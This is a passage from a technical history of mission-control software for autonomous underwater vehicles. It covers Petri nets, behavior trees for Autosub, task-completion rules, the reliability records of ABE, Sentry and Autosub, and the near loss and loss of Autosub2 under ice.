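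Each primitive was a small Petri net with the same four connections to the rest of the mission. Pascoal, Silvestre and Oliveira (2015), in *Vehicle and Mission Control of Single and Multiple Autonomous Marine Robots*, explain what a mark means in each:

| Place | Meaning of a mark |
|---|---|
| P1 | The primitive may start |
| P2 | The primitive must abort |
| P6 | The primitive has succeeded |
| P7 | The primitive has failed |

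Suppose a vehicle has to follow a survey line and record sonar data at the same time. One transition puts a mark in P1 of both primitives. When both have a mark in P6, another transition fires and starts the next line. If the sonar fails, its mark appears in P7 instead. The vehicle finishes the line, but the mission then deadlocks because the transition that starts the next line can't fire without a mark in the sonar primitive's P6. To prevent this, the author has to add a transition that reacts to the mark in P7, perhaps by aborting the line.

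Software can find this mistake before launch. It starts from the initial arrangement of marks, works out every arrangement that can follow, and checks for any where the mission is unfinished but no transition can fire. Pascoal and colleagues list the absence of deadlocks among the basic properties that the theory can guarantee.

The guarantee covers only the net, not the equipment. If the sonar program freezes and reports neither success nor failure, the mission also stops. A check of the net alone may miss this, because the net still allows for a report to arrive. The mission author still has to add a timeout and choose its length.

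Lisbon's engineers drew their primitives with the CORAL software tools, which also ran the nets in real time. They expected the nets for whole missions to become large and complex, so they specified a second set of tools, ATOL, for writing procedures in a programming language. ATOL was still under development in 1998, and MARIUS used larger Petri nets in the meantime. Later, a user could design a mission by clicking on a map and choosing actions from menus, and the software generated and compiled the mission program. This suited scientists who knew little about the vehicle, but it meant that few users would ever look at the net.

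CORAL also ran on the Phoenix vehicle in California. In *Strategic level mission control*, Healey, Marco and colleagues (1996) describe connecting it to the vehicle's middle level of software in place of the usual Prolog and running a mission in the test tank. Phoenix is one of the few vehicles in this history that ran two different kinds of executive. A tank mission could show that the two were interchangeable, but not which was more reliable.

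The Lisbon group's sea trials began with MARIUS. *Design, development, and testing at sea of the mission control system* (Oliveira, Pascoal and colleagues, 1996) reports tests at Sines, on the Portuguese coast, to validate the design. The group then applied the approach to Sirene, a 4-tonne shuttle for placing scientific stations on the seabed at depths of up to 4,000 m. *Vehicle and Mission Control of the Sirene Underwater Shuttle* (Oliveira, Silvestre and colleagues, 1998) describes the shuttle's control systems and its sea tests off Toulon in 1997. Sirene's executive handled fewer decisions than most. In a typical mission the shuttle sank under a ballast weight, released it about 100 m above the bottom, and then waited for an operator on the ship to order it toward the target.

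Infante, a major redesign of MARIUS, was 4.5 m long and had an estimated endurance of 18 hours. In the Azores, it crossed a geological fault near the island of Faial at a fixed depth and recorded a clear sonar image of the fault. Delfim, a small surface craft with the same mission software, mapped an underwater volcano.

Pascoal and colleagues write that a large series of missions had "consistently shown the reliability" of the system. The maps confirm that the vehicles carried out useful surveys, but they do not give the number of missions or failures. Delfim's missions are also weaker evidence of the executive's reliability underwater, because Delfim is a surface craft with satellite positioning and a radio link.

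### Girona's building blocks

A whole net becomes harder to check as the mission grows. If three parts of a mission run in parallel and each has ten possible arrangements of marks, together they can have up to 1,000. Checking the parts separately reduces this to 30, which is enough only if correct parts always make a correct whole.

Researchers at the University of Girona, in Spain, at first translated missions into Petri nets by hand. Later they wrote missions in the Mission Control Language, and a compiler assembled the nets from prepared blocks. *A mission control system for an autonomous underwater vehicle*, a doctoral thesis from the university, proves that certain properties of the blocks carry over to the mission built from them. One is reachability, which here means roughly that the net can always get from its start to one of its intended endings. Another is reusability, which means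 that a block can run again after it finishes.

This makes the language safer to use, because an author can combine blocks without analyzing the whole net again. It does not show that the mission is sensible, because a program that surveys the wrong area and then returns home still reaches one of its intended endings.

Girona's published tests of the approach moved slowly toward open water. *Mission control system for dam inspection with an AUV* used a Petri net to choose tasks and behaviors to carry them out, and tested the combination in simulation. *COLA2* (2012) describes a fuller system with three layers. The top layer held the mission in the Mission Control Language, the middle one ran the Petri net, and the bottom one controlled the vehicle. A mission's author could also define what each part of the mission needed and achieved, and let an onboard planner choose and order parts that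 somebody had already checked.

*COLA2* tests its architecture, which includes a Petri net, on a mission to follow an undersea cable. The cable-following behavior learned by trial and error in a simulator, then trained further in a water tank on the AUV Ictineu. The complete architecture ran the whole mission only in simulation, so the tank work tested the learned behavior more than the Petri net.

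The thesis also includes experiments with several real underwater vehicles, and Fenucci and colleagues note that *COLA2* provides the core functions of two later Girona vehicles, Girona 500 and Sparus II, which have very different thruster arrangements. This adoption is a good sign, but it is little evidence of the formal proofs' value, since nobody in these accounts counted the errors that the proofs had prevented.

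### The Autosub On-board Control System

In 2018 the National Oceanography Centre was replacing the control software of its Autosub fleet. *OCEANIDS*, by Furlong, Marlow and colleagues, describes two new types of vehicle that the centre was building for very different needs. Autosub Long Range 1500 was to travel up to 6,000 km in six months on very little power, while Autosub 2000 Under Ice was to carry power-hungry sonars for up to 72 hours. The centre wanted one system for the whole fleet so that engineers could reuse code, add sensors more easily, test in simulators and spend less time preparing each vehicle.

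These are mostly reasons of cost and convenience, and the team kept older algorithms and drivers where it could. But it also wanted vehicles that could change their plans in unfamiliar surroundings, and it chose behavior trees for the mission executive because they are more modular than ordinary state machines. Game developers had invented behavior trees to control computer opponents.

The software runs a tree by sending a signal called a tick to the top node at a fixed rate. The tick passes down to conditions, which check something, and actions, which do something. Each node that receives it returns Success, Failure or Running, except that a condition never returns Running. Sprague and colleagues give these rules for the nodes in between:

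| Node | What it does with a tick | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Tries its children in order, and stops at the first that returns Failure or Running | All children succeed | One child fails |
| Fallback | Tries its children in order, and stops at the first that returns Success or Running | One child succeeds | All children fail |
| Parallel | Ticks all *N* children | At least *M* succeed | More than *N* − *M* fail |

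In all other cases these nodes return Running. Furlong and colleagues instead describe the sequence node as stopping at the first child that returns Success or Failure. A vehicle that followed that rule would finish its dive and never start its survey, so the error is presumably in the text rather than the software.

The general tree proposed by Sprague and colleagues is a sequence of pairs. Each pair is a fallback containing a condition and an action that should make the condition true:

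```
SEQUENCE
  vehicle safe?              otherwise drop weight and surface
  continue order received?   otherwise prepare, then wait
  waypoints up to date?      otherwise load the new ones
  all waypoints visited?     otherwise go to the next one
  payload off, at surface?   otherwise switch off and surface
```

Halfway through a survey, a tick travels through the tree like this:

1. The vehicle is safe, so the first pair returns Success and the sequence moves on.
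2. The next two conditions are also true.
3. Some waypoints remain, so "all waypoints visited?" returns Failure. The fallback tries its other child, and the vehicle continues toward the next waypoint. This action returns Running.
4. The sequence stops there and returns Running. The last pair receives no tick.

If a leak starts, the next tick stops at the first pair, so the vehicle drops its weight and the waypoint action stops receiving ticks. The mission's author did not have to write a separate exit to the abort from the survey or any other phase, because the leak check comes first and covers them all.

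Constant rechecking can also undo a decision to abort. As the vehicle rises, the water pressure falls and the leak might stop. "Vehicle safe?" would then become true again, and the tree would send a damaged vehicle back to its survey. Sprague and colleagues prevent this with a flag that stays set once an abort has begun, like the latch the low-battery behavior needed in the layered-control example.

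The simplified tree that Furlong and colleagues published for Autosub Long Range 1500 has fewer branches:

```
SEQUENCE
  DIVING      move away from ship, descend to first depth
  go command received?
  SURVEYING   PARALLEL
                avoid obstacles
                follow track at set depth
```

The parallel node lets the vehicle avoid obstacles throughout the survey, but designers have to choose its threshold, *M*, carefully. If *M* is 1 and the avoidance branch returns Success whenever the way ahead is clear, the survey counts as finished as soon as it starts. If *M* is 2, both branches have to succeed, and a failure in either ends the survey phase. The node also has no rule for combining two different headings, so other software has to do that.

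By 2024, obstacle avoidance had its own module between the executive, or helm, and the guidance software. It can correct an order immediately, or propose a new path if a correction is not enough. It cannot impose the new path. The proposal goes back to the helm, which decides whether to use it, and any path the helm accepts passes through the same safety check. The default version only keeps the vehicle a minimum height above the bottom:

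> deepest permitted depth = present depth + measured height − minimum height

A vehicle that is 300 m deep and 70 m above the seabed can descend to 320 m if it must stay at least 50 m above the bottom. If the mission specifies 350 m, the module sends 320 m to the guidance software. The helm apparently measures the depth error from this corrected value, so the vehicle can still complete the task. In the layered-control example, a vehicle held above its waypoint by a depth limit might have kept trying to reach it until time ran out.

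### When a task counts as finished

Under the completion rule given near the start of this history, the Autosub helm starts the next task when the timeout expires, or when the vehicle is within both its depth tolerance and its acceptance radius. In a June 2023 survey, Autosub5 ran legs of about 1.6 km at 1.1 m/s, with an acceptance radius of 50 m. At that speed, a healthy vehicle starting at one end of a leg comes within 50 m of the other end after 1,550 m, or about 23 and a half minutes. If its depth is also within tolerance, the helm then starts the next task.

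Now suppose the timeout is 30 minutes and a fault in one of the two propellers slows the vehicle to 0.7 m/s. The control system is meant to keep a mission going after such a fault if the remaining equipment allows it. When the timeout expires, the vehicle has covered 1,260 m and has 340 m to go, but the task counts as complete and the helm sends the next one.

The gap in the survey could be larger than 340 m. On a new track, the guidance software finds the point nearest the vehicle and steers toward a point a set distance farther along (50 m on this mission), not toward the start of the track. If the next task is a parallel leg in the opposite direction, the vehicle will join it at least 340 m from its start. Both legs will then have a gap at the same end, although both may count as complete.

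The depth condition can also delay a task. At 1.1 m/s, a vehicle takes about 91 seconds to cross the middle of a circle with a 50 m radius. If it does not reach the right depth in that time, it overshoots the waypoint, and the guidance software turns it back toward the end of the track. The vehicle could go back and forth over the waypoint until the depth is right or the time runs out.

Moving on after a timeout is reasonable for a survey, since four complete legs and a partial one are better than a vehicle stuck on the first. It is riskier when a later task depends on an earlier one, such as when a vehicle must leave an ice-covered area before surfacing. Sprague and colleagues describe a behavior tree timer that returns Failure when time runs out, so that a fallback could try something else, such as repeating the leg. Girona's language also treated a timeout as a failure. Under the Autosub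 rule, the next task starts the same way whether the vehicle finished the last one or ran out of time.

### Trials on three kinds of vehicle

The centre's engineers had been testing the new guidance and control software in the water since 2021. Fenucci and colleagues present one mission for each of three types of vehicle:

| Vehicle | Propulsion and steering | Mission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
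| Autosub5 | Two propellers, four fins | Celtic Sea, June 2023: sonar survey of five 1.6 km legs, 50 m above the seabed | Followed the pattern, but slightly off the lines for most of the mission |
| Autosub Long Range | One propeller, rudder and stern fins | Whittard Canyon, same cruise: tracks of 14.2 and 15.6 km, moving up and down between 500 and 1,500 m | Followed both tracks, with a steady error in pitch |
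| Autosub Hover | Six thrusters | Dock in Southampton: six tracks at 2 m, some of them traveled partly sideways | Followed the tracks; roll control was worse at higher sideways speeds |

The errors came from guidance and control, not from the helm. On Autosub5, the team had switched off the correction for sideways drift, and the current was strong. A poorly tuned setting caused the long-range vehicle's pitch error.

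The canyon mission was the most demanding for the executive. The helm itself produced the up-and-down pattern. When the vehicle came within 50 m of its target depth, the helm kept that target for another five minutes and then switched to the other depth. The vehicle repeated this pattern over nearly 30 km, surfacing between the two tracks for a GPS fix. It could not measure its speed over the bottom, so the helm had to determine when each track ended from a less certain position estimate.

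These missions are good evidence that the same software can run very different vehicles, but weaker evidence for behavior trees. Fenucci and colleagues cite the 2018 tree design when they introduce the helm, but describe a mission as a fixed sequence of tasks, which a simple script could also have run. In their account, none of the three missions involved a leak, an obstacle that required a new path or a change of orders, the situations in which a tree should do better than a script. They also published only a selection of missions, without saying how many missions ended early.

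### The objection from Woods Hole

Thierauf considered behavior trees for the Sentry vehicle in 2025 and rejected them, arguing that they "struggle to scale", "cannot be re-tasked" or given new information, and do not reason about time. The design for the Autosub vehicles partly addresses these objections.

The claim about retasking is too strong. The 2018 tree checks on every tick for new waypoints, which can come acoustically from an operator or from onboard software that monitors the sensors. In one worked example, the vehicle follows new waypoints that arrive during the survey. The tree also checks for an order to surface. The new goal that Thierauf's team sent Sentry on dive 768 was to prepare for recovery, and the Autosub tree already had a branch for a very similar order.

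These examples were on paper, however, and the three missions that Fenucci and colleagues describe did not include a change of orders. An operator can also make only the kinds of change that the tree's author has prepared for. The operator can move the survey, but cannot ask the vehicle to meet another vehicle unless somebody wrote a branch for meetings before launch. The language-model planner at Heriot-Watt replaced whole trees during simulated missions, but an operator cannot check a replacement tree before the vehicle dives.

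Neither side offers measurements of how its approach scales. Adding a task to a tree usually means adding one branch, whereas a new state in a flat machine may need transitions to and from many others. But the branch's position matters, because a leak will not interrupt an alternative survey placed above the safety check. Trees also need flags to remember what has happened, such as the one that keeps an abort going. Ten such flags have 1,024 possible combinations, and the diagram does not show which of them can occur. A large tree may therefore be easy to extend but hard to check. The published Autosub trees cover ordinary surveys, so they don't show whether a tree for a much more complicated mission would remain manageable.

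Thierauf is mostly right about time. A behavior tree can limit how long a task lasts and check that the charge is above 25 percent, but it has no general way to work out whether the vehicle can finish one more survey line and still get home. An engineer could write a condition that calls a forecasting program, but that program, not the tree, would make the forecast. The Autosub completion rule has the same limitation, because a person chooses each timeout before launch and the rule does not adjust it when the vehicle falls behind.

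Thierauf also accepts that behavior trees can be useful inside a larger system and designed DINOS-R so that a tree can be one of its behaviors. A planner could then decide whether there is time for another survey, while the tree carries out the survey and responds to leaks.

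## Service records of working vehicles

The research AUVs with the longest published records mostly ran fixed lists of steps. ABE and Sentry, both from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, together made more than 900 dives, and Britain's first two Autosubs completed 382 missions. Most of this work collected data for scientists, but people on the ship made many of the decisions that a planner on the vehicle would make.

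### ABE and Sentry

ABE, the Autonomous Benthic Explorer, could dive to 4,500 m, hover and reverse. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Autonomous Underwater Vehicle ABE* describes its job as performing "a pre-programmed set of maneuvers". ABE made 222 dives between 1996 and its loss in 2010. In *ABE and Sentry*, a set of slides from about 2006, Yoerger, Bradley and Walden counted 199 dives, with more than 3,000 km of tracks near the bottom and more than 1,500 hours of surveying. That averages about 15 km and seven and a half hours of surveying per dive.

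ABE's less routine work included searching for hydrothermal vents in three phases. It looked first for the layer where vent water spreads out and then for the rising stem of the plume, and finally it photographed the vent. If each phase has its own dive, scientists can study the data and write a new script between dives. The slides also show temperature, cloudiness and chemistry readings being analyzed and passed to a "mission planner", which suggests that ABE chose some targets itself. The slides don't include the number of dives that used the planner.

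Sentry, ABE's successor, can reach 6,000 m. By 2025 its executive, called Mission Controller, had served on more than 700 dives, according to Thierauf. To prepare a dive, an expert uses a standard set of programs in Matlab, a language for technical computing, to define waypoints, survey zones and changes of altitude. The programs turn these into command strings, which Mission Controller carries out in order. In plain English, a list might read:

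```
descend; near the bottom, drop the descent weights
go to A, B, C, D          with two right-angle turns
survey lines 1 to 20      60 m above the bottom, 0.9 m/s
hold near the last line   until ordered to surface
```

The right-angle turns help an operator correct Sentry's position. Lindzey (2020), in *At Sea With Sentry*, an account by one of the vehicle's software engineers, explains that Sentry cannot measure its drift in mid-water, so its software assumes there was none. Once it reaches the bottom, the operator compares the path it reports with the path measured from the ship, which is easier when the path has a corner. The operator then sends a correction by sound:

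> shift = position measured from the ship − position Sentry reports

The correction keeps Sentry within about 10 m of its survey lines and prevents an error that could put the whole survey hundreds of meters out of place.

Operators also use the shift to move an entire survey sideways when another vehicle is working nearby. A false correction that places Sentry 200 m east of its true position makes it swim 200 m farther west. The survey keeps its shape, so this cannot add a line or send Sentry anywhere outside the shifted survey.

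Even on a perfect dive, people intervene twice, once to send the shift and once to order the ascent. At the end of the dive, Sentry stays in a holding pattern near the bottom until the ship is ready, because on the surface waves could damage it, a ship could run it over, and its acoustic link would stop working. If Sentry runs out of lines to follow, it aborts.

It also aborts if its charge drops below 9 percent or a critical program stops. As a backup, two transponders with their own batteries can release the ascent weights on command from the ship or when a countdown ends. Each transponder controls the main release for one weight and the backup release for the other, so either can drop both weights even if every computer on the vehicle has failed.

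### Help from the ship

Lindzey describes three dives on which a person made up for something the script or software could not handle:

| Problem | What the operator did |
|---|---|
| A corrupted sensor reading upset the position estimate, and Sentry ran off course | Recognized the problem and intervened |
| Sentry could not hold its altitude at 1 m/s | Lowered its speed, so that it completed part of the mission; a fin motor had failed |
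| Noisy sonar data made Sentry drop its descent weights too early | Ordered it to keep driving downward |

The third problem comes from a deliberately cautious rule for dropping the weights. Dropping them too early wastes time, but the rule accepts that risk because dropping them too late could send Sentry into the seabed. False alarms are tolerable because someone is watching.

Thierauf lists Mission Controller's limits. Operators can change basic settings such as speed and altitude, but they cannot add a survey zone or a zone to avoid. If Sentry detects a plume while ahead of schedule, it cannot decide to spend an hour investigating. It also cannot report why it did something unexpected. Operators predict its behavior mainly from experience and cannot prove that it will stay within safe limits.

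These limits are serious, but Thierauf was arguing for a replacement, DINOS-R, and overstates one of them by writing that neither the vehicle nor its operators can adapt a mission in real time after a failure. The operator who slowed Sentry down adapted its mission with one of the few commands available.

The acoustic link only partly explained the shortage of commands. In 2020 Sentry's detailed status reports each fitted into 64 bytes, but its modem could send about 2,048 bytes in 15 seconds under the best conditions. At 12 bytes per waypoint, that is about 170 waypoints, more than enough for a new survey. Lindzey was writing software to use more of that capacity. The team also wanted automatic position corrections, but had limited developer time and money.

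### How often Sentry's dives went to plan

After each dive, Sentry's operators write a short account of what happened. In 2026 Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, analyzed these reports for dives 300 to 750, which covered about 5,400 hours and 12,000 km. They sorted 445 dives by outcome:

| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No problems | 253 | 56.9% |
| Departed from the plan, but completed the mission | 168 | 37.8% |
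| Aborted | 24 | 5.4% |

On dive 510, for example, Sentry was surveying water chemistry at a vent site, following planned lines 25 m apart at heights from 5 to 40 m. A methane sensor on one side created so much drag that the vehicle wandered off its lines at speeds above 0.6 m/s. It still covered every height and surfaced on time. The operators decided to limit the speed on later dives.

If the dives were similar and independent, 24 aborts give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3.6 to 7.9 percent for the abort rate. This record is one of the best available for any mission executive because it includes hundreds of ordinary dives and counts the ones that went badly. Sentry also came back from every dive, which over 700 dives rules out a loss rate above 0.43 percent with the same confidence.

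Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, did most of the sorting. They agreed on 264 of 387 detailed classifications, and Thierauf and Scheutz settled the other 123 by hand. If both models made the same mistake, people might not have noticed. The reports also depend on what operators thought worth writing down.

The vehicle and its crew together achieved the 95 percent success rate. Thierauf and Scheutz report that either the onboard software or the operators resolved many of the problems, but they do not give a separate count for each. Without the operators, some of the 168 dives that departed from the plan would presumably have ended in an abort, though it is impossible to say how many.

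### Autosub's scripts

Autosub also relied on scripts, but its operators often lost contact with it soon after launch. In *On the Reliability of the Autosub Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (2001), Griffiths, Millard and colleagues reviewed the vehicle's first 240 missions. The earliest scripts averaged three lines. By mission 78, which lasted six and a half hours, scripts had grown to as many as 97 lines.

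Ernits, Dearden and colleagues, in *Diagnosis of Autosub 6000 using Automatically Generated Software Models*, show what such a script looked like in 2010, on a later vehicle. It consists of blocks, each of which waits for an event. Simplified, their example reads:

```
WHEN mission starts     power 300 W, fins angled to dive, rudder 5 degrees
                        depth threshold 1,000 m, timer 18 min
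WHEN depth reached      power 250 W, stay 100 m above the bottom
                        follow line 1, timer 62.5 min
WHEN line 1 finished,
  or timer runs out     follow line 2, timer 62.5 min
```

The third block starts even if the vehicle has not finished line 1, as under the newer Autosub completion rule, but the second block waits only for the vehicle to reach 1,000 m. If the vehicle never did, something outside this part of the script would have to respond when the 18 minutes ran out. Each script could have up to two separate endings for missions that went wrong.

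Sources disagree about the design of the computers that ran these scripts. Fenucci and colleagues wrote in 2024 that early control systems used either a single process for all tasks or a network of processors. They cite a 1998 paper on Autosub by McPhail and Pebody as an example of the first kind, which they call monolithic, but that paper's title describes a "distributed, networked, control architecture".

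Autosub-1 as a whole had a distributed architecture. Small processors called nodes ran different parts of the vehicle and exchanged messages over a network. *Autosub-1. Implicatons of using distributed system architectures in AUV development* (Perrett and Pebody, 1997) presents the network as an alternative to one large central computer, which would have needed complicated wiring that was hard to change. This design also made the parts easier to test, since a development system could stand in for a node that the engineers had not yet built. *LONTalk as a Standard Protocol For Underwater Sensor Platforms* (Smith, Healey and colleagues, 1997) reports that Autosub-1 went from tethered tests to full autonomy in under six months.

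Autosub6000 also had a network, but its decisions were more centralized, with one component running the script and sending commands to the others. This may be what "monolithic" means in the 2024 paper. Pebody is an author of both papers, so a misunderstanding of the old system seems unlikely, though the citation could be a mistake. Either way, a distributed set of computers can carry out a fixed mission.

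Autosub became much more reliable as it moved from tests to scientific work, until a setback in 2000:

| Missions | Dates and main work | Distance | Faults | Faults per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–55 | June to October 1996, dock and harbor tests | 34 km | 2 | 5.9 |
| 56–88 | November 1996 to April 1997, trials | 199 km | 13 | 6.5 |
| 89–122 | October to December 1997, Scotland and Florida | 242 km | 17 | 7.0 |
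| 123–179 | March 1998 to May 1999, including Bermuda | 616 km | 13 | 2.1 |
| 180–216 | July to November 1999, mostly science in the North Sea | 1,034 km | 5 | 0.5 |
| 217–240 | March to June 2000, Scotland and the Strait of Sicily | 869 km | 14 | 1.6 |

Griffiths and colleagues attribute the setback partly to a new recovery float and an abort system that dropped its weights for no reason. The change of vehicle may also have contributed. Oceans Wormley, a website about the laboratory where the program began, lists 216 missions for Autosub1 and 166 for Autosub2. If missions were numbered continuously across the two vehicles, the last row of the table covers Autosub2's first missions.

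Human error was the most common kind of fault. Griffiths and colleagues concluded that faults rarely involved the vehicle's autonomy, but that depends on how mistakes in mission scripts are classified. On mission 121, the script lacked a command to surface at the end. The omission did no significant harm, but it was an error in the part of the software that decides what the vehicle does next. Such a mistake counts as human error when a person writes the script, but would count as a failure of autonomy if a planner made it. By 2010, Ernits and colleagues were describing errors in scripts and settings as a significant cause of failed or partly successful missions.

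Griffiths and colleagues also estimated how the chance of a fault changed with distance. Their formula for the probability of traveling *x* km without a fault was:

> *R*(*x*) = exp[−(*x* / 403.9)^0.678]

By this estimate, a 150 km mission has a 40 percent chance of a fault. If the first 10 km pass without a fault, the chance of one on the rest falls to 35 percent. They therefore recommended following the vehicle at the start of a long mission, when the crew can still call it back.

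The advice is sensible, but the formula may exaggerate the benefit. It pools all 240 missions, and the early ones were shorter and more prone to faults. This can make the risk appear to fall with distance even if it stays constant during each mission. In two of the five groups of missions that could be analyzed separately, the estimated risk rose with distance.

A simple script also made some faults easier to diagnose. On one Autosub6000 mission, a fin sensor failed and the rear fins stuck in a diving position. The script commanded a shallower depth, but the vehicle kept descending until it passed its depth limit and dropped its abort weights. Earlier in the mission, it had also gone far below its commanded depth, but as planned, because the script had fixed the fins at a diving angle. The vehicle did not log its commands, so a program that monitored only depth could not distinguish a fault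 from a normal dive.

Ernits and colleagues solved this by automatically turning each script into a model of what the vehicle should be doing. They added these models to Livingstone 2, a diagnosis program that grew out of Brian Williams's work at NASA. In tests on about 85 hours of logs from eight missions, the program raised no false alarms and detected the fin fault eight seconds before the weights dropped. It missed the fault when run without the script model.

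The method worked because the scripts had no loops, so a program could easily list every stage of a mission. The same software checked new scripts before launch, for example to see whether the vehicle could reach its waypoints in the time allowed. Ernits and colleagues report that these checks had already reduced errors.

### REMUS and HUGIN

REMUS and HUGIN have done a great deal of naval and commercial work. Operators of both generally prepare the mission before launch as a list of tasks or legs, and a ship can follow a HUGIN and send it corrections by sound. Fenucci and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Hagen for networked control, and that paper apparently describes HUGIN, so the vehicle may also have been an early example of the approach.

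The reliability of REMUS and HUGIN vehicles is harder to compare with Autosub's or Sentry's. In 2001 Griffiths and colleagues knew of only one other published account of an AUV's reliability, a 1999 paper about REMUS called "AUV bloopers or why Murphy must have been an optimist". They called it insightful but qualitative. It could help explain how missions went wrong, but it didn't provide a failure rate. For the HUGINs operated by the survey company C&C Technologies, analysts looked at availability, the share of time a vehicle was ready for work. Availability matters to customers who pay by the day, but a vehicle counted as available can still have a faulty script.

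REMUS can take commands from a backseat computer, so even a full count of one vehicle's missions may combine some run by its maker's controller with others run by MOOS-IvP. A record of hours at sea is useful for judging an executive only if it also identifies the software that controlled the vehicle.

### What the records leave out

The main figures for the Woods Hole and Autosub vehicles are:

| Vehicle | Period | Recorded work | Mission control | Source |
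|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autosub, first 240 missions | 1996–2000 | 2,994 km | Script | Griffiths and colleagues |
| Autosub2 | 2000–2005 | 166 missions | Script | Oceans Wormley |
| ABE | 1996 to about 2006 | 199 dives, over 3,000 km, over 1,500 survey hours | Preprogrammed, with some vent searches | Yoerger and colleagues |
| Sentry, dives 300–750 | Up to 2024 | 445 dives analyzed, about 5,400 hours, over 12,000 km | Mission Controller | Thierauf and Scheutz |
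| Sentry, all dives | Up to 2025 | Over 700 dives | Mission Controller | Thierauf |

The records show that scripts can work reliably for years on the tasks people choose for them, but this is not evidence that scripts are more reliable than planners, because crews rarely tried the missions for which a planner would be most useful. According to the National Deep Submergence Facility's *AUV Sentry Users Guide* (2018), the vehicle typically does systematic surveys but can do more adaptive missions "in some cases".

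Comparing success rates directly could be misleading when crews assign different missions to different executives. Suppose a script and a planner each complete 95 percent of ordinary mapping missions, but the script succeeds in 40 percent of searches for a moving plume and the planner in 60 percent. If crews sensibly use the script for mapping and the planner for plume searches, the script's record will show 95 percent success and the planner's 60 percent, although the planner is as good at mapping and better at plume searches.

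Judging a dive by whether it meets the goals set before launch also favors scripts. If Sentry completes a perfect map but passes an undiscovered vent, the dive report will list no problems. A planner that left the map unfinished to investigate the vent might have produced better science, but the dive might have been recorded as less successful.

Crews also choose the conditions. Sentry's expedition leader can cancel a dive because of weather, a malfunction or a dangerous seabed, and nobody on shore may overrule that decision. This protects the vehicle, but the record therefore contains little evidence of how Mission Controller would perform in conditions that experienced people chose to avoid.

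### Why crews kept using scripts

Many customers want the vehicle to follow a predictable path. Sentry was originally meant to map the seabed at night so that Alvin, a crewed submersible, could use the map the next day. Mapping requires evenly spaced survey lines. Lindzey notes that even spacing often matters more than placing each line at exact coordinates, which is one reason the team hesitated to let Sentry correct its own position from measurements that jump around.

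An AUV must move predictably to be safe around other equipment in the water. The National Deep Submergence Facility's *AUV Sentry* (2024), a set of slides for researchers, advertises both "pre-programmed missions" and routine work alongside other operations. Sentry cannot detect something as thin as a cable, so its crew typically keeps it at least 200 m to the side of other instruments or 100 m below them. On one dive, scientists were able to lower an instrument into the middle of Sentry's survey area because they knew where Sentry would be and timed the work carefully to avoid a collision. If Sentry had been free to follow a plume, someone would have had to restrict its route or keep the instrument out of the water.

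Sentry's crew also plans its dives, more slowly than software would. A typical team has five people, including a mission planner who works with the scientists at sea. Recharging and preparing the vehicle takes about 16 hours, which gives the team time to study the last dive and write the next script. Changes made less than four hours before launch may delay it. The team can sometimes accept changes up to 45 minutes before launch, but a group that expects to need this regularly must arrange it at least a year ahead because it affects staffing.

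This arrangement works well for features that stay put, such as a shipwreck or a lava flow, but it is slow for a plume that may have moved by the next morning. Thierauf argues that scientists have to plan several exploratory dives where an adaptive vehicle might need only one. A day on a large research ship can cost more than $100,000, so an extra dive is expensive even if the ship does other work in the meantime.

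Ship time also makes it costly to test replacement software. There is only one Sentry, and it would cost millions of dollars to replace. In 2020 its engineers had no complete set of spare hardware for testing, so they tried new software in simulation, while the vehicle was on deck, and during its ascents. Autosub's team faced the same problem in the 1990s, when one vehicle served as prototype, demonstrator and working platform. Any failed experiment could leave a scientist without data, and Griffiths and colleagues saw repeated reliable missions as the way to win scientists' trust.

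Once scientists trust a scripted vehicle, they have little reason to offer their dives to test a new executive. The first dive with DINOS-R used time that the National Science Foundation had funded specifically for engineering, so no scientist had to risk a dive on it.

Thierauf's team is also developing a web tool that would let scientists draft missions themselves and check them alongside the operators. Currently, the scientists explain what they want and an expert writes the commands, which takes time and leaves room for misunderstanding. The tool could reduce both problems even if its output were an ordinary script.

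## Losses, near losses and inquiries

Sentry's operators can correct its position or slow it down because the ship stays within acoustic range. Autosub2's operators could not help it in this way on August 22, 2004, when ice blocked its route home off northeast Greenland, but the vehicle found a way past on its own. Six months later it stopped under an Antarctic ice shelf, where nobody could reach it. The inquiry into the loss could not establish exactly what had gone wrong, but it changed how the vehicle's owners prepared for later missions.

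### An ice keel off Greenland

*Autonomous underwater vehicle collision avoidance for under-ice exploration* (Pebody, 2008) describes the near loss of Autosub2. The vehicle was on the return leg of a 144 km, 24-hour mission under sea ice when it met a keel, the submerged part of a mass of ice. The keel was about 30 m deep and had drifted across the planned route.

The vehicle's engineers had deliberately kept its collision avoidance simple. It used sensors that were already on board, and it had only one maneuver:

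```
START IF  an object ahead is closing and less than 100 m away
          or the vehicle has less than 50 m of water to operate in
THEN      go back 1 km along the track
          increase the safety margins above and below
          try again on a parallel track, chosen at random,
          up to 500 m to either side
IF CLEAR  return to the original course and margins
```

Autosub2 cruised at about 1.7 m/s, so an object 100 m ahead was about a minute away. Each retry added roughly 2 km and 20 minutes, which was little for a vehicle with a range of 400 km. Autosub2 got past the keel on its third attempt.

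A random choice works well here. If a keel blocks half of the 1 km band in which the vehicle picks its new track, for example, each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, and the vehicle gets past within three attempts seven times out of eight. A planner could have chosen a better track only with a map of the keel, which the vehicle did not have. But every attempt would fail if the barrier were wider than the band, so a vehicle with this maneuver also needs a limit on how long it keeps trying.

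Sea ice had also drifted over the planned recovery point, so the ship transmitted a regular series of chirps. When Autosub2 had heard four in a row with the right spacing, it turned toward the source. This homing system worked at ranges of up to 15 km and let the mission end at a location that the script did not specify.

Homing also caused trouble on the next vehicle, Autosub3, according to *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007). In July 2005 its homing failed and it set off in an uncontrolled direction, partly because its internal network had dropped the message reporting the loss of the homing signal. In May 2006 it switched to homing just before a dive and headed north. The ship chased it at 9 knots and stopped it with an acoustic command.

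The homing mode should have ended after two minutes, but a configuration error would have kept Autosub3 on its last heading indefinitely. An outdated radio order had similarly kept an Odyssey II heading toward a boat in 1995. The ship could catch Autosub3 in open water but could not have followed it under an ice shelf.

### The loss under the Fimbul ice shelf

An ice shelf is the floating edge of a continental ice sheet. In February 2005, Autosub2 traveled about 25 km beneath the Fimbul ice shelf in East Antarctica and returned with the first sonar image of the underside of an ice shelf. On its next mission, number 383, on February 16, it stopped under about 250 m of ice, between 14 and 17 km from the open sea depending on the account.

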